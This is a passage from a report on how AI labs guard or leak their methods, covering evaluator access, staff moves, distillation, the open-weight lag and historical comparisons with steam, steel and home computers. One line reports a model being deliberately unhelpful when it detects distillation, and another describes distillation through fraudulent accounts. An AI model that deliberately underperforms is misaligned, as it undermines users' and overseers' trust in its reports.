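| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
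| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data and staff for four months | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Each evaluator at OpenAI gets the access needed for a particular task. This suits a company that wants a specific question answered, but an evaluator who can look around freely is more likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

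The terms also bar Apollo from publishing anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but if an employee knows of a problem that left no written trace, publishing it depends on the company's confirmation. The employee also has to be willing to talk to an outside evaluator a few weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over doing so.

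## How knowledge leaves closed labs

OpenAI can't stop an employee in California from joining Anthropic, though it can stop Apollo from publishing what an employee says. Employees also know far more than visiting evaluators. Some knowledge would get out even if a lab never lost anyone, because rivals study its products, train on its models' answers and often reach the same results independently.

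### Staff who change employer

Trade secret law forbids departing researchers from taking code or documents. But they remember which experiments failed and roughly how much data was enough, and a new employer can use that to skip months of trial and error. Confidentiality agreements may cover this knowledge, but the old employer can hardly prove why a rival decided not to try something.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, all direct competitors. Some left with colleagues, and a group can take know-how that no single member has. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's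 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, moved to Anthropic in June, and two others from the AlphaFold team soon followed.

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for each one who left. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research.

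The decline coincided with the stricter rules, but other changes in the same years could also explain it. Current and former staff told Nolan about large pay offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. The 2023 figure may also be unusually high, because Google merged its Brain division into DeepMind that quarter and Zeki may have counted some transferred staff as new hires.

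Anthropic, the leavers' most popular destination, generally doesn't publish its work on making AI more capable, so it would be an odd choice for someone who left mainly to publish, unless that person worked on safety. But the scientists who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 said the restrictions had driven some people out. Finding out how many would require comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind held back with similar colleagues whose papers it approved.

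London-based DeepMind slows the loss with noncompete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, the period is often six months for people on projects such as Gemini and can be a year for senior researchers. Some spend it on "garden leave", fully paid but barred from working elsewhere. Google said the contracts were standard and that it used noncompetes selectively because the work is sensitive. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes a former employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, said he got messages every week from DeepMind staff who wanted to escape their contracts.

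Garden leave protects a lead in much the same way as the six-month embargo on papers. Employees will still remember a training method after six months, but it may be out of date by then. Garden leave is expensive, since the company pays people who are not working, and it may put off recruits who expect to change jobs again.

British courts can enforce a noncompete they consider reasonable. California does not enforce them, and in 2023 it extended this rule to agreements made elsewhere. According to TechRepublic, some of DeepMind's British researchers have considered moving to California for that reason, although a British court might still enforce their noncompetes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so they have to rely on pay, shares and interesting work to keep most of their staff.

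### What a product reveals

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares a breakthrough at one lab to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model, but several other labs had reasoning models within months, some apparently trained with several times less computing power. The article also repeats a second-hand claim that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these dates suggest.

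AlphaFold 2 is a better-documented case. DeepMind showed in late 2020 that the system could predict protein shapes very accurately, but at first only outlined its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The two teams published their papers on the same day in July 2021, so the academics had worked out their design without DeepMind's details. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy for the proteins from the contest that AlphaFold 2 had won, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train.

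RoseTTAFold's makers knew roughly what kind of design had worked. Researchers can also make the same discovery without such a hint, as British government mathematicians and American academics did with public-key cryptography in the 1970s. This probably happens often in AI, where the labs start from the same published papers, use similar chips and try to improve on the same tests. Such cases are hard to count, though, because a lab that makes a discovery second may keep it secret.

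A closed lab also cannot stop a rival from publishing. Once DeepSeek published its paper on R1, competitors no longer needed OpenAI's method for training o1 to get started, though OpenAI's method may have been better.

A competitor that knows exactly what to do still needs time and chips to do it. In Epoch AI's example, a new training run might take three months, and the leading lab keeps improving its models in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on computing power in 2025 as Anthropic did. They also spend much more on computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could easily learn the leading labs' methods.

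### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects answers to many questions from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, but the answers alone can be enough. The idea dates from 2006, and companies regularly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was telling developers how to distill its models through its API, as Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* recounts.

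To test how much a student model can learn, DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The table shows some of the results Epoch AI collected. Model sizes are the number of weights used for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
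| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student did almost as well as R1 on the easier mathematics test, but only somewhat better than guessing on the science test, which gives four answers to choose from. Distillation therefore seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI's rough guess is that a lab could use distillation to get close to a leading model's general ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The lab would still need its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

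A developer that copies a model in this way gets some of its abilities without learning how the other company produced them. It may therefore have to copy the next model too.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million. These accusations come from a competitor, and the totals don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

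American companies learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot had released Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use it. Not every Chinese company has approved of distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

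In response, the American labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. According to Techzine, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt at distillation. The three companies also share information about such attempts through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's rules have explicitly banned customers from using its models to write training data or grade answers for a competing model. Services that pass on direct access to its models now need its permission, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

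Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to train its student models. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than DeepSeek used, while a 99 percent cut would have left it with 1 billion.

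Hiding a model's reasoning from people who want to copy it also hides it from researchers who want to know how the model reached an answer, or whether it reasoned honestly.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the delay before one matches the best closed models gives a rough measure of how long a closed lab's lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated this delay for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

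The gap has not been shrinking steadily. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and gives a similar figure of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026.

The gap is wider on some tasks. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind. In the summer, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

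The benchmark figures probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models are also more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. And the comparison leaves out models that closed labs have finished but not released. Still, open-weight models now compete for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

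Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. American companies have released some too, but have kept their best models closed. On Epoch AI's index, the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored about 141, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out the same week. In April 2026 Google released the weights of Gemma 4 31B, but not of its Gemini models.

### Do AI secrets leak faster than earlier ones?

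In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly technological information leaked from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new one worked within about a year. Published knowledge can take longer to have a visible effect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how research spreads, and found a typical delay of 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. But those delays include the time the second firm needed to do its own work and publish it.

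Epoch AI's and Mansfield's figures don't show that AI companies' methods leak faster than other firms' did. The lag in AI, at four to seven months, looks roughly a third to a half as long as in Mansfield's study, but the two studies measure different things. Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, and Epoch AI measures when somebody has released a model that performs as well. A competitor may know a method for months before it has a finished model, or may match a model through distillation without ever learning the method. Epoch AI also counts from a model's release, while Mansfield's first figure concerns decisions made before there was a product to sell.

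GPT-4 shows how much the two delays can differ. By December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek had also published a detailed account of how it built the model, so other developers could learn how to build one at least as good as GPT-4. But OpenAI had still not published GPT-4's size or described its training data. Competitors could do without those details, but scientists needed them to study why GPT-4 worked or to check whether its training data included the test questions.

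## Whether AI research was industrialised faster than earlier technologies

Google bought Hinton's three-person company about five months after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The first successful synthetic dye reached the market almost as quickly. William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old chemist in London, discovered it by accident in 1856 while trying to make the malaria drug quinine. He patented the dye, mauve, and opened a factory to make it the next year.

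Industrialisation begins with steps such as buying a start-up or opening a factory. It also requires companies to sell a product that depends on the discovery and to overtake universities in the field's best work. Some companies later restrict what their researchers publish. The table gives the number of years from discovery to each of these events for AI and five earlier technologies. The intervals are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by almost a year.

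| Technology and starting discovery | First company, laboratory or programme devoted to it | First major product | Universities lose the lead | First serious restriction on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dyes: mauve, 1856 | Perkin's factory, 1857 (1 year) | Mauve, 1857 (1) | German company laboratories, 1870s and 1880s (about 15 to 30) | No clear date |
| Electricity: induction, 1831 | Edison's Menlo Park laboratory, 1876 (45) | Edison's power stations, 1882 (51) | General Electric's laboratory, 1900 (69) | No clear date |
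| Nuclear fission, December 1938 | Manhattan Project, 1942 (4) | Atomic bomb, 1945 (7) | Manhattan Project, 1942 (4) | Physicists withhold papers, 1940 (2) |
| Transistor, December 1947 | Bell Labs, 1947 (0) | Hearing aids, 1952 (5) | Never had it | Bell Labs keeps it secret for six months, 1947 (0) |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | Genentech, 1976 (3) | Human insulin, 1982 (9) | Has not clearly happened | None comparable |
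| AI: AlexNet, 2012 | Google and Facebook, 2013 (1) | ChatGPT, 2022 (10) | Between 2013 and 2022 (1 to 10) | GPT-2, 2019 (7); GPT-4, 2023 (11) |

Michael Faraday discovered induction, the effect by which a moving magnet produces a current in a wire, and generators depend on it. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to transplant genes using recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. Three years later, Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist.

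The column on universities losing the lead is the least exact. For AI, it uses the Brookings benchmark figures, in which companies passed the halfway mark between 2013 and 2022. Nobody kept such a count for dyes or electricity, so the column uses the dates when large companies set up their own research laboratories. General Electric's was the first in the United States, but companies probably led much of the practical work on electricity before 1900, so 69 years may be too long. In molecular biology, universities still do much of the leading basic research.

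The result also depends on which product is counted. AI took ten years if the product is ChatGPT, but one if it is Google's search of users' photographs, which in 2013 already used a neural network that grew out of the Toronto group's work. ChatGPT is a better match for mauve or insulin because, like them, it was something customers wanted for its own sake, whereas photo search was a small feature of a service people already had.

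### Four starting dates for AI

AI's rank depends even more on which discovery the count starts from. Here the end points stay the same, but the count starts from four different events.

| Start | Years to the company laboratories of 2013 | Rank among the six technologies | Years to ChatGPT | Rank among the six technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 57 | Last | 66 | Last |
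| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | 27 | Fifth | 36 | Fifth |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | Joint second, with dyes | 10 | Fifth |
| Transformer, 2017 | 0 (they already existed) | Joint first, with the transistor | 5 | Joint second, with the transistor |

How quickly AI industrialised depends on the starting point. It was the slowest of the six technologies if counted from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, but it could be considered one of the fastest if counted from the Transformer.

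One way to choose the starting points is to match events of the same kind. Faraday found a scientific principle, but for decades generators were too weak for most industrial uses. AlexNet showed that a method from the 1980s worked far better with more data and faster chips. Its closest counterpart in electricity is probably the improved generator, or dynamo, that several inventors developed in 1866 and 1867, about ten years before Menlo Park. A fair comparison should start from the principle in both fields or from the convincing demonstration in both. AI was faster either way, taking 27 years from the principle, compared with 45 for electricity, and one year from the demonstration, compared with about ten.

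The same test gives a mixed result for recombinant DNA. If the principle is the double helix, discovered in 1953, Genentech followed 23 years later, slightly sooner than Google and Facebook followed backpropagation. From the demonstration, AI took one year and recombinant DNA took three. These differences are too small, and the choice of principle too debatable, to show that either field was industrialised faster.

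Companies also did AI research long before 2013. Of the four people who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, one worked at IBM and another at Bell Labs. LeCun joined Bell Labs two years after the 1986 backpropagation paper. If any corporate research counts, the gap is zero years from the workshop and two from the paper. Businesses had known about the idea all along, so the long delay before the hiring and spending of 2013 seems to have come mostly from a shortage of data and computing power.

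### Why the cases are hard to compare

AlexNet looks like a natural starting point because of what came after it. The other technologies in the table also succeeded on a very large scale, which is why historians remember when they began. High-temperature superconductivity, which IBM scientists discovered in 1986, started faster than most of them, but its industry is still small. If the sample included such cases, many of the intervals would have no end date, and AI would look faster by comparison.

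Later technologies also had the advantage of existing institutions and funding. When Faraday discovered induction, there were no corporate research laboratories, and German dye makers and American electrical companies had to create them. Part of electricity's 45 years is therefore the time it took to invent such laboratories. By 1976 Swanson could draw on an established venture capital industry, and by 2013 Google had billions of dollars from advertising. AI's speed is therefore better compared with that of the transistor and recombinant DNA than with that of electricity.

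The transistor scores zero years because Bell Labs, which had existed since 1925, made the discovery itself. The work never had to leave a university, so the score doesn't show that anyone moved quickly. Starting AI from the Transformer creates the same problem, because most of its inventors worked at Google. A company can even be older than the discovery that makes its field important. Cetus, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1971, two years before Cohen and Boyer's result, and used automated methods to look for useful microorganisms. DeepMind was founded in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

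Fission raises a different difficulty, because a government industrialised it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that President Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, just over three years after fission was discovered, and that the army tested one in July 1945. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the final cost to 1946 was $2.2 billion. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

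The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, and it never needed to make a profit. No AI company has had that freedom. Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison because it had to sell electricity, and it took much longer to develop. Calder Hall in Britain, the first nuclear power station to supply electricity on an industrial scale, opened in 1956, about 18 years after the discovery of fission.

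### Spending as a share of the economy

Research can also industrialise by becoming large and expensive, which is best measured by spending. In the conference paper *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres, their chips and their power supply from 2025 to 2032, which would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The largest earlier boom in the comparison was the railways, at 2.24 percent a year between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*.

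These estimates changed considerably within a few months. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put AI at 2.8 percent and the railways, over a slightly longer period, at 2.4 percent. The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet* reports that an October revision put AI at about 3.2 percent. The March draft also put interstate highways at 1.6 percent and telecoms at 0.8 percent, but CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives slightly more than 1 percent for each in the September version. AI is ahead of the railways on all of these figures, though the margin was small in March.

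| Investment | Period | Share of US GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Yearly average |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Yearly average |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6%, later a bit over 1% | Yearly average |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8%, later a bit over 1% | Yearly average |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 0.4% | Peak year |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | 0.4% | Peak year |
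| AI data centres | 2025 | 1.3% | Estimate for one year |
| AI data centres | 2025–2032 | 2.8% to 3.6% | Forecast yearly average |

The railway figure is money that investors spent, while most of the AI figure is a forecast. Bloomberg Opinion's *The AI Spending Boom Is Massive But Not Unprecedented* estimates AI spending at $387 billion in 2025, or 1.3 percent of GDP, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. For 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* gives a projection of close to $600 billion within the United States, or a little under 2 percent of GDP. Spending would have to average about 4.3 percent of GDP over the remaining six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's September estimate, although the three sources don't cover exactly the same spending.

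CNA reports that the industry would have to earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors the return they expect on this spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year.

It is hard to say whether AI investment has already passed railway investment as a share of GDP. Fortune (2026) adds up the planned spending of five large technology companies plus OpenAI, Anthropic and other start-ups, and gets $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP. That is around or above the railway average, but these companies also build data centres in other countries. The newsletter Apricitas puts the AI boom well above the peaks of electrification, broadband and the interstate highways. But the analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited by Bloomberg Opinion, put railway investment in the late 1800s at 6 percent of GDP,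 and AI is still far below that. His figure is probably for the peak, since it is nearly three times Van Nieuwerburgh's average.

A broader measure makes AI look less exceptional. Bloomberg Opinion also gives total US investment in computers, other information equipment and software, which was 4.4 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 4.6 percent at the end of 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom. These figures leave out imported equipment, which AI companies buy in large amounts, but they raise the possibility that some AI spending has replaced other technology spending.

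The same spending would also buy less lasting capital in AI than it did on the railways. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that AI chips lose their value over four years. A company that bought chips in 2025 may need new ones by 2029, whereas railway companies could use a bridge or a cutting for many decades.

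Investment in AI has also risen a little faster than in earlier booms. In a chart by the investment firm Vanguard, AI investment had risen by a total of about 1.1 percentage points three to four years into the boom. Investment in railways and post-war car manufacturing peaked at about 1.3 points near the fifth year, and in telecoms at about 1.2 points slightly later. The average rise was roughly 0.31 points a year for AI, 0.26 for railways and cars, and 0.22 for telecoms.

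Much of the money spent on data centres does not fund research, and neither did the money spent on railway track. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are closer to what the labs do. Spending on each peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. Berg and Ho put Apollo's peak at 0.8 percent, but they count all of NASA's spending.

In 2025, AI data centres took about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Companies seldom publish how they divide their computing between experiments, training and customers, so it is unclear how much of this was research. If at least 31 percent was, AI research alone matched or exceeded the Manhattan Project's peak. This is a strict test because it compares only AI's research with all of the Manhattan Project's spending, most of which went on building and running uranium and plutonium factories. If data centres are counted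 as the equivalent of those factories, AI was well ahead.

### How quickly people used it

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the early web. The Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*, a summary of a talk by the economist Shane Greenstein, notes that the browser company Netscape had about 100 million users by 1998, some four years after it started. OpenAI reached about a billion in a little over three years.

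The speed at which people took up a product doesn't show who did the research behind it or whether they published their methods. The web came from CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory, and spread quickly partly because CERN let anyone use it for free. The Manhattan Project industrialised research within a few years and had no consumers. ChatGPT could also spread through phones and internet connections that people already had, while each new user of electricity needed a wire to the house.

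*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order of events for technologies with many uses. The technology first becomes better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity gains show up in the statistics only later. Research can move into companies before any of this happens, as AI research did in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT.

### AI's rank on each measure

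The dates don't support the claim that AI moved into companies faster than any earlier technology. If the count starts in 2012, AI moved into dedicated company laboratories quickly, but Perkin was about as quick with mauve, and Genentech took only two years longer. If the count starts in 1986, only electricity was slower than AI.

AI took longer than most of the other technologies to produce a major product. The gap between AlexNet and ChatGPT was a year longer than the gap between recombinant DNA and the insulin made with it. Even counting from the Transformer, ChatGPT took as long to appear as hearing aids using transistors did after the transistor was invented.

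The strongest evidence that AI research was industrialised unusually fast is how soon companies took the lead from universities. They did so within ten years of AlexNet, compared with about 15 to 30 years in dyes, and they have not clearly done so in recombinant DNA. Fission research left the universities sooner, but a wartime government took it over. However, if the count for AI starts in 1986 instead of with AlexNet, companies took between 27 and 36 years, no faster than in dyes.

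AI research stayed open longer than research on fission or the transistor. American physicists were holding back fission papers by 1940, and Bell Labs kept the transistor secret from the day it worked. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 seven years after AlexNet, but released it within months. It stopped describing how it built its main models 11 years after AlexNet. Counted from the Transformer, these intervals are two and six years, so only the temporary restriction on GPT-2 came as early as the one on fission.

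AI spending has already passed the peak shares of the Manhattan Project and Apollo and the average share for electrification. It will pass the railways' average over a comparable period only if companies keep increasing their spending for several more years.

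## How commerce opened and closed sharing in steam, steel, dyes and home computers

Physicists at first published their work on fission, but began to withhold it within two years. Cornish steam engineers, by contrast, worked for decades under a restrictive patent and began to publish their designs only after it had expired.

### Cornish pumping engines

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall flooded easily, so their owners needed steam engines to pump out the water. Coal was expensive there because it had to come by sea from Wales. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that used much less coal because it condensed the steam in a separate chamber, so the cylinder did not need reheating at every stroke. Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The best earlier engine had a duty of about 9.5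 million, and Watt's design eventually reached 26 million (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*).

Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal. Parliament had extended the patent to 1800, and it covered any engine with a separate condenser. When a local engineer, Jonathan Hornblower, developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to him, which held up his work. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, but Boulton and Watt won the resulting court case in 1799. Engines hardly became more efficient in these years. Once the patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt.

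For about ten years after the patent ended, the mines saved on royalties but neglected their engines. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, named after Joel Lean, the respected engineer who compiled it. It listed each engine's duty, its design and how its operators ran it. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick put up a new kind of engine, which used high-pressure steam, and left others free to copy it. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, reported that since 1821 the average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million. The duty of the best engines had risen from 47 million to over 100 million, nearly four times that of Watt's.

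High-pressure steam and the *Reporter* arrived almost together, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari gives a good reason to credit the *Reporter* with part of the improvement. No theory explained why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel, so engineers had to compare many engines and copy what worked. In 1838 one sceptic calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could have a duty above 44 million, a figure that Cornish engines had already passed.

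Deep learning is in a similar position, since theory seldom predicts which change to a model will improve it. Results from other people's training runs are therefore very useful, but only if readers know how the runs differed. The *Reporter* printed the designs next to the results, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave the test scores but left out the design.

Mine owners gained from publication because they usually held shares in several mines and benefited when a better design spread from one to the others. More efficient pumps also made the whole district's ore more valuable. The engineers worked for many mines on separate commissions, so a high figure in the *Reporter* brought them more work. AI researchers benefit from publishing in much the same way, but the owners of AI companies mostly don't. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, but has much more to lose if Gemini falls behind.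 AI labs can also lose customers to a rival with a better model, while mines lost little when a neighbour had a better pump.

Cornish engineers came to dislike patents. Cornwall accounted for 9.4 percent of British steam-engine patents before 1813, but only 0.9 percent from 1813 to 1852, when its engines were the best in the country. Most mines waited to install an engine that Arthur Woolf had patented in 1804 until the patent expired in 1818. Woolf did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

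Bessen and Nuvolari point out in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that mines could share heavily and still make a lot of money. Dolcoath, which published far more engine results than any other mine in their table, paid its investors about £20 for every £1 they put in. But these figures don't show that sharing caused the profits, because among the other six mines, publishing more did not go with higher returns. The mine that published least had the second-highest return, and the one that published third most paid back only 16 percent of the investment.

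The *Reporter* came out until 1904, and no firm ended the sharing by becoming secretive. Engine efficiency had stopped rising quickly by the late 1840s, though, and cheaper deposits elsewhere then ruined the Cornish mines. Their share of the world's copper fell from about two-thirds in the 1820s to 3 percent in the 1870s.

### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

In 1983 the economist Robert Allen called this kind of sharing "collective invention". Competing firms freely tell each other how they designed their new equipment and how well it works, and each then improves on what the others have done. Allen found that between 1850 and 1875 the ironmakers of Cleveland, in north-east England, shared details of their blast furnaces in engineering journals, at meetings of engineering societies and in conversation. Over that period the height of new furnaces rose in small steps from about 50 feet to 80 feet,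 and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit. Both changes saved fuel.

As in Cornwall, engineers had no good theory to work from, and consultants moved from firm to firm and wanted a reputation. Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, adds that most of the ironmakers also owned or leased local ore mines. Better furnaces made the ore more valuable, but only if furnaces improved across the district. Ore therefore let the ironmakers earn money from an improvement they didn't sell, roughly as advertising did for Meta when it gave away Llama.

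The Cleveland firms needed new furnaces to make iron, and each one they built a little taller was also an experiment. An AI lab also learns something from every model it trains to sell, but it runs many other experiments purely to find better methods. If it shares those results, it gives away knowledge it paid for separately, which the ironmakers rarely had to do.

### American steel

Henry Bessemer's process made steel by blowing air through molten iron. In the United States, two groups each held patents that the other needed to use the process, and in 1866 they put the patents into a pool. Any firm could buy a licence for $5,000 plus a royalty on each ton. The licence came with plans for a mill and detailed instructions. Licensees could send two people to train at the pool's mill in Troy, New York, and in return had to open their own mills to the pool.

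The engineers shared more than the licence required. The top five or six met often, and one of them, John Fritz, recalled that "what each of us knew was common to all". Alexander Holley, who designed most of the mills, wrote 15 to 20 technical reports for licensees. The price of a ton of steel rail, minus the cost of its iron, fell from $122 in 1867 to $27 in 1877.

Firms had to pay to join this pool, so it was less open than the sharing among Cornish or Cleveland engineers. In 1877 the members closed it by forming a new pool around the unexpired patents, including ten of Holley's, which only firms already making Bessemer steel could use. AI has nothing quite like the earlier pool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, but this helps them guard their methods from others, much as the second steel pool did for its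 members.

### The Homebrew Computer Club

Meyer (2003), in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, sees the same sequence in American steel and early personal computers. First comes an invention or a change in the law. Hobbyists and new firms then experiment and share their results, and some of them turn the work into an industry. If the new firms keep their research secret, the network that produced them disappears.

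The Homebrew Computer Club first met on March 5, 1975, in a garage in Menlo Park, California. The only personal computer then on sale was the Altair 8800, a kit without a screen or keyboard. Members brought their own machines to meetings and explained how they worked. Steve Wozniak designed the Apple I and II to show off at the club, and plans of the Apple I circulated freely (his account appears in RealClearHistory's *Homebrew and the Birth of Apple*, 2019). The club's newsletter ran to 21 issues by December 1977, according to History of Information's *The Homebrew Computer Club Holds its First Meeting*.

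In February 1976 the newsletter printed an open letter from Bill Gates, whose young company, Microsoft, had written a programming language for the Altair. Gates complained that most hobbyists had copied it without paying. Two months later the Palo Alto Times article *Micro-computer fans form firm* (1976) reported that Wozniak, who still designed calculators at Hewlett-Packard, was going into business with Steve Jobs. The Computer History Museum traces at least 23 companies to the club.

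Apple printed circuit diagrams of the Apple II in its manual, because customers would buy more computers if other firms made software and accessories for them. But when Franklin, another company, copied Apple's built-in programs into a rival machine, Apple sued and won on appeal in 1983. AI labs similarly publish detailed instructions for building products on their models but forbid customers to use the models' answers to train competing models.

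AI research also fits Meyer's pattern fairly well up to this point. A small network of academics kept neural network research going for decades, shared their results, and then took jobs in the new industry or founded its companies. But unlike the club, the academic network has survived, because universities still pay most of its members.

### When sharing costs a firm little

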